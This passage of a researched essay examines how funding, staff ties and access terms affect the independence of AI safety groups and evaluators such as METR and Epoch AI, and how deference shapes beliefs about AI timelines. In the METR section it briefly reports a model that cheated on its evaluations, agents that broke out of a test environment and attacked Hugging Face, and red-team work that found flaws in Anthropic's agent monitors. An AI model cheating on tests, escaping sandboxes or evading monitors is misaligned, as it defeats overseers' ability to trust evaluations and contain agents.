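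Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had left Anthropic's board that May, replied in November 2024 with a list of corrections in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that most guesses about why his team had rejected someone were wrong, and that the team often liked a project but was the wrong funder for it. He said the team also advised more than 20 other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental matters, including whether AI poses any risk of global catastrophe. He thought that AI companies were creating enormous risks and that his grantees criticised them too rarely.

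When commenters pressed him on politics, Muehlhauser confirmed part of Habryka's complaint. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser did not say which kinds, but said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He also said that other donors had millions available for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka did not believe this, and thought groups would avoid working with Republicans rather than risk their main source of income. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre proposals.

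Muehlhauser posted 32 examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies, gathered by a colleague, to show that such criticism was common. He called the list a convenience sample, and withdrew two entries when Habryka pointed out that they came from journalists Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining 30 rule out any general ban on criticism. Muehlhauser had earlier said that several grantees regularly criticised the companies in their official communications, but most of the 30 are individuals' posts on X, and six come from one account. The list is also no measure of how often grantees criticise the companies, or how harshly they do so compared with similar people who receive no money from Good Ventures.

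The evidence supports Habryka's explanation of the limits better than Dickens's, because the funder confirmed a political limit and nobody has documented one that protects Anthropic. A list of rejected applications with the reasons for each would help settle the question, but grantmakers almost never publish one, partly out of kindness to the applicants.

### Fear of offending a donor

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field in "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They wrote that they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether they should publish it, whether EA funders would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

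One sympathetic reader thought the paper was well within the normal range of academic dissent and could not understand why anyone had advised against publishing it. Another noted that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where one author worked, had received a steady flow of grants from Open Philanthropy, and complained that people kept moving from "these concerns could be real" to "they are real". Cremer and Kemp had acknowledged that the fears about funding might be unwarranted. Their account is good evidence that people around them were afraid of losing money, but it gives no example of a funder punishing anyone. Even a mistaken fear can bend the debate if it leads a researcher to drop a paper.

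A later group of critics responded to the demand for examples of suppressed work by saying that nobody can list criticism that people were too frightened to publish. That is true, but it would be equally true if no such criticism existed. Anonymous surveys could help show whether it does, or a trusted outsider could collect abandoned drafts.

Moskovitz has come closer than anyone else on the funding side to conceding that funding can influence debate without instructions. When Habryka told him that staff and grantees were being careful about what they said, he agreed, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This is weaker evidence than a survey, because he was relying on Habryka's account and Habryka had reason to be aggrieved, but it carries some weight because donors have little to gain by admitting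 such an effect.

### Who joins and what they learn

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest academic description of how ideas spread through AI safety. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came to unite several communities, and describes four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. All four give newcomers something useful along with a set of assumptions. For example, students who ask for careers advice learn which problems the adviser considers important, and prize competitions show entrants which answers win.

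But every academic field does this to some extent. Economists also recruit people who like economics and reward work that other economists admire. Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth without comparing it with others, so their study cannot show that AI safety narrows people's views more than other fields do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the worry more sharply, suggesting that researchers concerned with existential risk escaped the problems of universities by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of the universities' strengths.

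In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026), Abraham Rowe describes feeling this pull from inside the movement. He was leaving his job to start a charity, where he and others estimated he could do the most good, but he kept receiving subtle signals that this was a mistake. People told him to move to San Francisco, where his influence over the future would supposedly be 10 to 1,000 times greater, and offered him jobs that paid far more than he needed for no clear benefit to the world. He noticed that these jobs lost all their appeal when he imagined them without the money or the closeness to power. Many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

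Rowe had felt something similar in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into the movement. He wrote a critical post then and regretted never publishing it. He did not think the cases were otherwise alike. He wrote that Anthropic is a legitimate company and that many people he had met there were thoughtful and generous. He admitted he did not know how well calibrated his feelings were.

His account is useful because he noticed the temptation before he gave in to it, but he is only one person, and he resisted. One commenter offered the simplest alternative explanation, that the people urging him to go west just disagreed with him about where he would do the most good. Another pointed out that probably thousands of well-qualified people in EA still could not find a job in the movement, so the money was not reaching everyone.

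The replies to Rowe also discuss whether AI companies change the people who join them. Ben West said he knew few convincing examples. The people he could think of who had moved into capabilities work seemed to have been comfortable with it from the start, and one had told him that a safety fellowship mainly taught them that they did not share the other fellows' fear of extinction. This suggests that companies attract people who are already comfortable with the work rather than changing their views. A user called calebp objected that clever people corrupted by money would look just like thoughtful colleagues with reasons that are hard to dismiss, so West's standard of proof would miss most cases. West partly agreed, but thought this gave the idea of corruption too much weight. People who regretted doing capabilities work usually told him that they knew they disagreed with their leaders but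 thought leaving would be worse.

Both are partly right. A study can't detect absorption by asking people about it, so it would have to record their views before they arrive.

### Predictions about Anthropic's money

In March 2026 a writer on the EA Forum put the worry about Anthropic's money in a testable form. The writer argued that EA's choice of AI safety as a cause led its members to join AI companies, some of which became very valuable and made their staff rich. The staff now plan to give much of the money away through advisers and charities that EA built, and some of it will go to the groups that are supposed to watch the companies. The writer compared this to Moloch, which the blogger Scott Alexander had used as an image for systems that drive everyone in them to a result nobody wanted, but admitted that the older idea of regulatory capture fitted better.

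On this view, a group is captured once dependence on a donor has eroded its ability to report something that would hurt the donor, even if it has not yet hidden anything. The writer compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

Anthropic has thousands of employees with varied opinions, and some of them may well give to the company's critics. The writer replied that the argument needs only a general tendency, and predicted the following by about March 2031:

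- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share, more than 40%, of all funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on AI development will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's as a whole.
- The budget of METR, the evaluator, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR gets substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

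The writer would accept that they were wrong if, by then, more than half the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

It is too early to score any of this, and nobody publishes the current share. The last good estimate, from December 2024, was that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for the field. Habryka's rough figure for yearly spending on AI safety in late 2024 was $400 million, which may include some spending by companies. If other donors kept giving that much, Anthropic money would need to reach about $267 million a year to make up 40% of the total. That is about 0.2% of what the founders' pledge was worth after the first day of trading, or 1% over five years. If other donors gave three times as much, it would take 0.6% a year. The founders could therefore fulfil the prediction without intending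 to, but it may still fail, because most of their money could come later or go to medicine or poverty.

The threshold also needs a definition. If the foundation that holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares sells some and gives the proceeds to a safety group, that money comes from Anthropic shares too, so the field could pass 40% before any employee donates. The figures also overlap. If 45% of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry, the first prediction would come true, but half of the condition for abandoning the argument would also be met.

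The prediction about binding limits would be more informative, but someone would have to choose the list of organisations now, before anyone knows which ones grew. A single grant can double a small group's income, which distorts comparisons of growth rates. The Future of Life Institute, one of the critics the writer expected to miss out, received a huge gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 and may not need Anthropic's donors. The exception for outside money makes the prediction about METR hard to refute, because fast growth would count against it only if the money came from the industry.

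Even if all three came true, they would show that groups depend on Anthropic's money, not that they stay silent because of it. Better evidence of capture would be a dependent group withholding a damaging finding. The best evidence against capture would be a group publishing such a finding while it still needed the money.

### Silence or alarm

Dickens and the March post raise the concern that money makes safety groups too gentle with AI companies. Other critics say it makes people too frightened of AI. Gebru has argued since 2022 that rich donors turned speculation about superintelligence into a well-funded field, at the expense of people whom AI already harms. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Both critics have interests of their own, since Gebru runs a research institute that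 also depends on foundation grants, and Sacks was a technology investor in an administration that wanted faster AI development.

Both accusations can be true at once, even though they sound like opposites, because one concerns how dangerous a group says AI is and the other concerns how harshly it criticizes particular companies. A policy institute could exaggerate the danger of AI and still go easy on Anthropic, which might suit a company that presents itself as the careful one.

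Different grantees also face different pressures. A technical group that needs early access to a company's models has a reason to be polite to that company. A student group that competes for grants by showing how urgent the problem is has a reason to make AI sound more frightening. A think tank that needs meetings with sceptical legislators may play down the danger, whatever its donors believe. One commenter under Muehlhauser's posts said that people in EA who privately think the fear of AI is nonsense feel heavy social pressure to take it seriously. Another thought that sceptics soften their views inside EA while believers soften theirs outside it. Matthew Barnett, a sceptic on many of these questions, said that nobody had censored him, though people had largely ignored his arguments.

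The public funding decisions don't neatly fit the accusation that Good Ventures rewards fear of AI, or the accusation that it buys silence about the companies. Habryka reports that MIRI, one of the most frightened groups, could not get funding through Open Philanthropy in 2024, and PauseAI US, another such group, says that it was refused too. Muehlhauser was also able to find 30 examples of criticism of the companies. The donors may instead favour the view that AI is very dangerous but that people can work with the companies. Many thoughtful people hold that view without a grant, so to find out whether the money adds to their number, someone would have to compare grantees with similar groups that have other sources of income, and score their publications separately for how much danger they describe and how often they criticise a company by name.

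## How independent the evaluators are

AI companies run most of the published tests of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that appear in 75 system cards, the reports companies publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing, and developers had funded some of them.

Two disputes show how an outside evaluator can depend on the company it tests. One is about METR's relationship with Anthropic, and the other about OpenAI's secret funding of a mathematics benchmark made by the research institute Epoch AI.

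### Kevin Bass's allegation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. He suggested METR for the job, according to Xataka's profile *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Two days later Bass (2026) published the viral post on X that accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success.

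Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, and that Good Ventures is the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR and its donors. He reasoned that METR could not risk harming Anthropic, because much of that money would disappear if the company failed, and concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He names no payment from Good Ventures to METR in the post, and refers readers to a follow-up for the evidence.

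Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are in his foundation, which is probably Good Ventures. Bass's claim that they make up most of the portfolio is doubtful. If Good Ventures' reported $10.1 billion included no Anthropic stock, the shares would be about 20% of the combined total at the lowest estimate of their value in May, $2.6 billion, and 43% at the highest, $7.7 billion. The shares have risen since, so the claim may be closer to the truth now than when Bass made it.

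The link from Good Ventures to METR is much weaker. METR thanks a long list of donors on its website, including the Audacious Project, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but it is incomplete, ending with "many others", and it includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden. Good Ventures' money could reach METR through a pooled fund without being named, though there is no public evidence that it has.

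In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. The team became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. It is unclear how much of the grant money the team used, but none of it can have come from Anthropic shares held by a foundation, because Moskovitz and Tuna did not move their stake into one until early 2025.

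Moskovitz denied benefiting personally, and Berger said the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving, but neither reply deals with METR. Protos reports that a commenter told Berger that a Coefficient Giving board member who was also a large METR donor would have an obvious conflict of interest. That is true, but the commenter only raised the possibility that such a board member existed.

Bass could have made a better case with other names on METR's list. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Jane Street invested in Anthropic in 2025. METR does not publish whether these donors still hold Anthropic shares or how much each gave, and Schmidt made most of his fortune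 at Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Still, these links connect Anthropic investors to METR without the gap in Bass's version.

### How much money, and for what findings

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from their employees or at their direction. This rule addresses the main worry of people who expect Anthropic's newly rich staff to fund their own watchdogs. As METR states it, however, the rule does not cover outside investors, so a foundation with a billion dollars of Anthropic stock could apparently still donate.

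METR accepts free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models, and calls the amount significant. Its staff use them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Their value hasn't been published, so outsiders can't tell how much METR depends on them.

In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Protos doubled this in a subheading to "annualized funding commitments of $142M". That figure isn't a budget, because donors may pay a commitment over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. METR's first institutional-scale funding was a grant of about $17 million, its share of a $38 million project with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Even if METR had used all of the 2022 grants to its parent body, they would equal about 2% of the $71 million.

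Nobody outside METR can work out what share of its funding comes from people with Anthropic stock. Its confidentiality policy, which has six levels from public to internally siloed, covers funding and relationships with AI companies (METR, 2026). Some donors want anonymity, and many charities keep such details private. Transluce, another evaluator, took money that METR refuses but discloses the amounts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

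Some evidence suggests that METR could survive losing a donor. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* An organisation with more money than it can spend on staff has less reason to please any one funder.

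The last question is whether METR's findings have favoured Anthropic. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's list of updates included seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work and three of OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic publishes risk reports and invites METR to review them. The results do not show obvious favouritism. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found several.

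METR's most embarrassing findings do concern OpenAI. They include an unreleased model that repeatedly cheated on its evaluations, and agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But the attack happened, and an honest evaluator would have reported it.

A proper test would be to give several experts the evidence from different companies with the names removed, and compare their conclusions with METR's. No one has done this. Even then, Bass's theory would be hard to refute, because he thinks Anthropic profits from both reassurance and fear, and so would benefit from either a mild METR report or a harsh one.

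| Link in the allegation | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Documented | He says so himself |
| The foundation is Good Ventures | Inferred | The filing names no private holdings |
| The shares were most of its assets in September | Unsupported | About 20% to 43% on published figures |
| Money from those shares reached METR | Unsupported | No known payment; pooled funds leave it possible |
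| METR's budget depends on it | Unsupported | METR does not publish amounts by donor |
| METR's findings favour Anthropic | Unsupported | Published results look similar, but nobody has run a blind comparison |

### People who move between the two

METR's personal ties to Anthropic are better documented than any financial dependence on the company. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, ran the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, used to work on AI safety at Open Philanthropy. METR also has ties to Anthropic's competitors. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and she held OpenAI shares that she could sell only at intervals. She says she made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of that equity.

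Much of this movement is hard to avoid. Barnes has explained that companies' arguments about the safety of their models increasingly depend on training details, so METR needs people who understand current research. METR competes for these people with the companies it evaluates.

A more serious case came up in November 2026. METR published an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, less than two weeks before Anthropic set the price of its shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluation industry, reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR itself had disclosed the talks. But it also answered "No" to the standard question of whether any evaluator worked for the company at the same time, which was accurate because the question covers only current employment.

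The same checklist missed Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI. He and METR are open about where he works, and nobody has shown that either person changed a finding. In the Anthropic case, it isn't clear which way a biased evaluator would have leaned. A finding that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research would have worried people who fear losing control of AI but might have pleased investors.

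A donor's influence is spread across a whole organisation and may be slight for any one researcher. But an evaluator who expects a job offer from a company at several times their salary has a large personal interest in that company's goodwill while judging it.

### Access on the company's terms

Even an evaluator with no conflicted donors or staff needs a company's permission to see its non-public information. METR has to worry about this more than most, because its best work depends on information that only the companies have. In a June 2026 report to its supporters, METR (2026) said that the deep access it had for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In return, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to a copy of METR's announcement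 on backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR told readers not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because the tests had been informal pilots. The new arrangement at Anthropic goes much further than those pilots.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without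 revealing what it covers.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what their six embedded colleagues see. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR able to check the team's conclusions.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, which reviews the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk reports, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. Waiting until then may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to write a review that Anthropic likes.

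Negotiation and publicity may have influenced METR's terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei had promised the previous month that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed, and the published terms are much closer to what Amodei promised.

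Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Its largest flaw is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic chose METR, and the agreement it announced in September was for eight weeks, Protos reports. An evaluator whose access expires every two months has to keep the company willing to renew it, even if the company doesn't pay it. Reuters reports that one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it might make a small evaluator even more dependent on a single company.

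Anthropic also set its own conditions for a good evaluator, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR appears to be financially independent, apart from the free tokens, but it is not fully independent operationally because it needs Anthropic's systems to do this work. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to reconcile with the conditions because it has a large business helping other companies adopt Claude.

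### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, belongs to the same community as METR and has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a collection of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Nearly all the problems were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised the answers from the internet. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The paper that introduced the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

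On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said that it had scored about 25%, one of the most impressive results in the announcement. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until mid-January 2025, when an Epoch contractor using the name Meemi wrote on LessWrong that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's role. Meemi thought contributors should have been able to consider whether their work might help make AI more capable before they agreed to do it.

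Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong and accepted much of the criticism. He said that until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who was paying or how much of the data OpenAI could see. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and it had not named the company. He regretted that Epoch had not pushed harder for the right to tell them. Carina Hong, a mathematician at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, and that most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

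OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of them, along with their solutions. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them. He also said Epoch would check results independently using a set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that this set was still in development. Epoch had not checked OpenAI's score when OpenAI announced it. Glazer believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

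A company can benefit from seeing a test's problems even if it never trains on them. Its engineers can see which kinds of problem the model fails and collect similar examples to train on, or they can use the scores to choose between versions of the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either with FrontierMath, but a promise not to train on the problems would not rule it out.

Epoch tested o3 when OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025. The model scored about 10%, well under half of the figure in the headlines. This did not show that OpenAI had cheated, because its December chart had also included a lower score, for a version of the model that used less computing power, and Epoch's result was in line with it. Epoch had also used a newer version of the problem set, and the released model was not identical to the one OpenAI had shown in December. If OpenAI had trained the model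 on the answers, the public version would probably have scored higher than 10%. Epoch published a result that made its sponsor's announcement look less impressive, which is better evidence of independence than a policy would be.

Epoch also published an explanation of the arrangement in January, promised to tell future contributors about funding and access, and withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When it added a harder set of problems later in 2025, also funded by OpenAI, it disclosed the funding and how many problems it had withheld. Epoch AI now states on its website that it created the benchmark in partnership with OpenAI, that it receives funding from some large AI companies, including Google, and that some of its research may help to advance AI.

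Epoch's mistake was to agree to a contract that stopped it from disclosing the funding. The funding alone need not have been disqualifying, since someone has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems, and AI companies have more use for such problems than most. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) goes further and argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger, established industries. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore disagrees with METR about whether evaluators should take companies' money, but an undisclosed sponsor would be a problem on either view.

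### What independence requires

The two cases suggest four requirements. Each can fail while the others hold.

- **Money:** No one who stands to gain from the result pays enough to influence it, and outsiders can see who paid and how much.
- **Access:** The evaluator can examine what it needs, and the company cannot end that access because it dislikes a finding or see the test beforehand.
- **People:** Nobody doing the assessment owns shares in the company, worked there recently or is discussing a job there.
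- **Freedom to publish:** The evaluator decides what to conclude and when to release it. The company can remove only narrow kinds of information, and the evaluator can tell readers that it has done so.

In the table, 2 means that the arrangement meets a requirement, 1 that it does so in part and 0 that it fails.

| | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | FrontierMath, December 2024 | FrontierMath, from 2025 |
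|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1: no company funding, but free tokens and no amounts by donor | 0: OpenAI paid and the contract kept it secret | 1: OpenAI paid, openly |
| Access | 1: unusually deep, but Anthropic can end it | 0: OpenAI had most of the answers and Epoch had not tested o3 | 1: Epoch tests released models, but OpenAI still has most of the answers |
| People | 1: an evaluator in job talks took part, and METR disclosed it | Not scored: no known conflict | Not scored: no known conflict |
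| Freedom to publish | 2: no veto, and METR can contest redactions | 0: Epoch could not name its sponsor | 2: Epoch published a score far below OpenAI's |

These scores are judgments, and a stricter reader might give METR 0 for people, since disclosing the job talks did not remove the evaluator's interest in the outcome. METR's 2 for publishing is based on the terms Anthropic announced in October, while Epoch's is based on something it has already done. METR's score would be equally well supported if it published a finding from inside Anthropic that the company would rather have kept quiet, and still had its desks there afterwards.

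## Deference to leaders and its effect on shared beliefs

Outside evaluators can test existing models, but nobody can test when AI will transform the economy or how likely it is to kill everyone, and few people have time to work through all the arguments. Most people in AI safety therefore take some of their beliefs from others, and would do so even if no donor or company had a stake in the answer.

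### When deferring makes sense

Deferring to experts is often sensible. Someone planning a picnic should trust the weather forecast over their own reading of the sky, because forecasters make predictions every day, anyone can see whether it rained, and forecasters have measurements the picnicker lacks. Experts on AI's future have much less of a track record, since most of the events that matter have not happened yet. Independent evidence is also scarcer, because these experts tend to read and talk to one another.

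When people defer to others who are themselves deferring, many can come to share a belief based on little evidence. Suppose fifty people have to guess whether a crate holds mostly red or mostly white balls. Each in turn draws a ball in secret, puts it back and announces a guess. Any one ball has a two-in-three chance of showing the crate's main colour. If the first two people say red, the third should say red even after drawing a white ball, because two draws outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so all fifty end up saying red based on two balls.

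Economists call this an information cascade. If people go by their own ball whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the line settles on the wrong colour about one time in five, even though nobody has lied or been foolish. If all fifty instead wrote down the colour they drew and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a hundred. In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this game with students, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where one could start.

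### Fifty opinions worth two

People seldom copy each other outright. More often they have read the same essays and trust the same friends, so their mistakes overlap. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth, where *n* is the number of people and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *n* independent estimates each have variance *s*², their average has variance *s*²/*n*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) times as large, the same as for a smaller group of independent estimates.

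| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The opinions of fifty people whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5 are about as informative as two independent opinions, and adding another 450 such people barely helps. Five people who formed their views separately would be a better guide. This calculation concerns only shared errors, so agreement among people who have each found the truth does not make their opinions less informative. Nobody has measured *r* for opinions about AI, which would require many forecasts by the same people on questions that have since been settled.

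### Cremer's argument

In 2020, Cremer, who later wrote "Democratising Risk" with Kemp, described how EA might increase this correlation. In her account, the movement aims to do as much good as possible with each dollar or hour, and people who share that aim prefer "value-aligned" colleagues because a team that agrees on the basics wastes less time arguing. But such a team also tends to share blind spots.

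Cremer thought EA's culture reinforced deference to its leaders. A few central organisations gave out money, jobs and advice, and people moved between them. Members prized intelligence and admired certain leaders for it, so someone puzzled by a leader's decision had to consider that they might not have understood it. Small disagreements were welcome and made members feel open-minded, but anyone who objected to a basic assumption risked looking unintelligent. People who didn't fit in left or never joined, and the leaders chose new grantees and staff from those who remained. She did not think any of this required bad intentions.

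Her best numbers came from EA surveys, in which between 64% and 81% of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She said this could be because consequentialism is correct or because something such as selection or groupthink draws EAs towards it. Selection alone seems enough to explain the gap, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who already judge acts by their results. These figures also don't measure beliefs about AI.

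Cremer acknowledged that much of her argument rested on her own experience between 2015 and 2020, and she asked for research on how uniform the movement's thinking was. A reader who shared her worry about hero worship thought her examples of it, including fans' compliments to MacAskill in a question-and-answer session, were just ordinary politeness. Cremer also complained that nobody had defined "value-aligned". *What actually is “value-alignment”?* later offered a definition, arguing that in practice the term rarely means dedication to doing good and usually means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views.

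### Whom people say they follow

The best evidence on deference about AI is a small survey from October 2022, reported in *Deference on AI timelines*. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive.) It asked 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Two answers came up at least twice as often as any other, respondents' own inside view and Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. (Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early.)

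The survey's organisers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, with Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 forecast in one group and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. If the errors of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano correlated at 0.7, a respondent who named all three had the equivalent of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent opinions. That respondent might have overestimated their protection against error.

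Anyone could answer the survey, so the sample may not represent forum users, let alone the people who make decisions about AI. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as deference and what counted as an inside view, so someone who spent an hour with Cotra's spreadsheet might call the result their own view. A commenter suggested that people may like to think they have an inside view, and that the survey showed whom they claim to defer to. Even so, the survey is evidence against the strongest version of Cremer's worry, because many respondents claimed to think for themselves and the rest did not all defer to the same person.

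Listeners usually can't tell how someone arrived at an AI timeline. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to say whose views they relied on instead of just announcing "median 2040", meaning an even chance by that year. Otherwise, ten people who all got the date from Cotra sound like ten independent forecasters. To avoid starting a cascade, one commenter on *Broad Timelines* states odds closer to what they believed before deferring, but admits that those beliefs are hard to separate from the ones they hold after deferring.

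### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's reputation on AI timelines rested largely on a draft report she released in September 2020, often called "biological anchors" or "bio anchors". It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as software that would raise the growth rate of the world economy from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Her median date was 2050.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure this, so she combined several estimates based on biology. The smallest, about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, came from the computation a human brain does over a lifetime of learning. The largest, about 10⁴¹, came from the computation involved in the evolution of brains. These differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each estimate.

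She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three and a half years, depending on the estimate, until they could improve no further. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise the amount of computation a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

Yudkowsky published a long attack on this method in December 2021. He thought its premises were plainly false because engineers do not build machines the way evolution built brains. If he had to guess the direction of the error, he thought Cotra's dates were too late. Defenders replied that similar comparisons between natural and man-made things work tolerably well in a few cases where people know the answer. One defender still described the method as the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others.

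Cotra called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she asked readers not to share it in simplified form. People used it anyway, though not always for its forecast date. Kokotajlo told anyone who asked about timelines to start with Cotra's report, which he called the best thing ever written on the subject. He then explained why he thought her numbers were too cautious. When he put his own numbers into her spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

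### Yudkowsky's charge and the corrections

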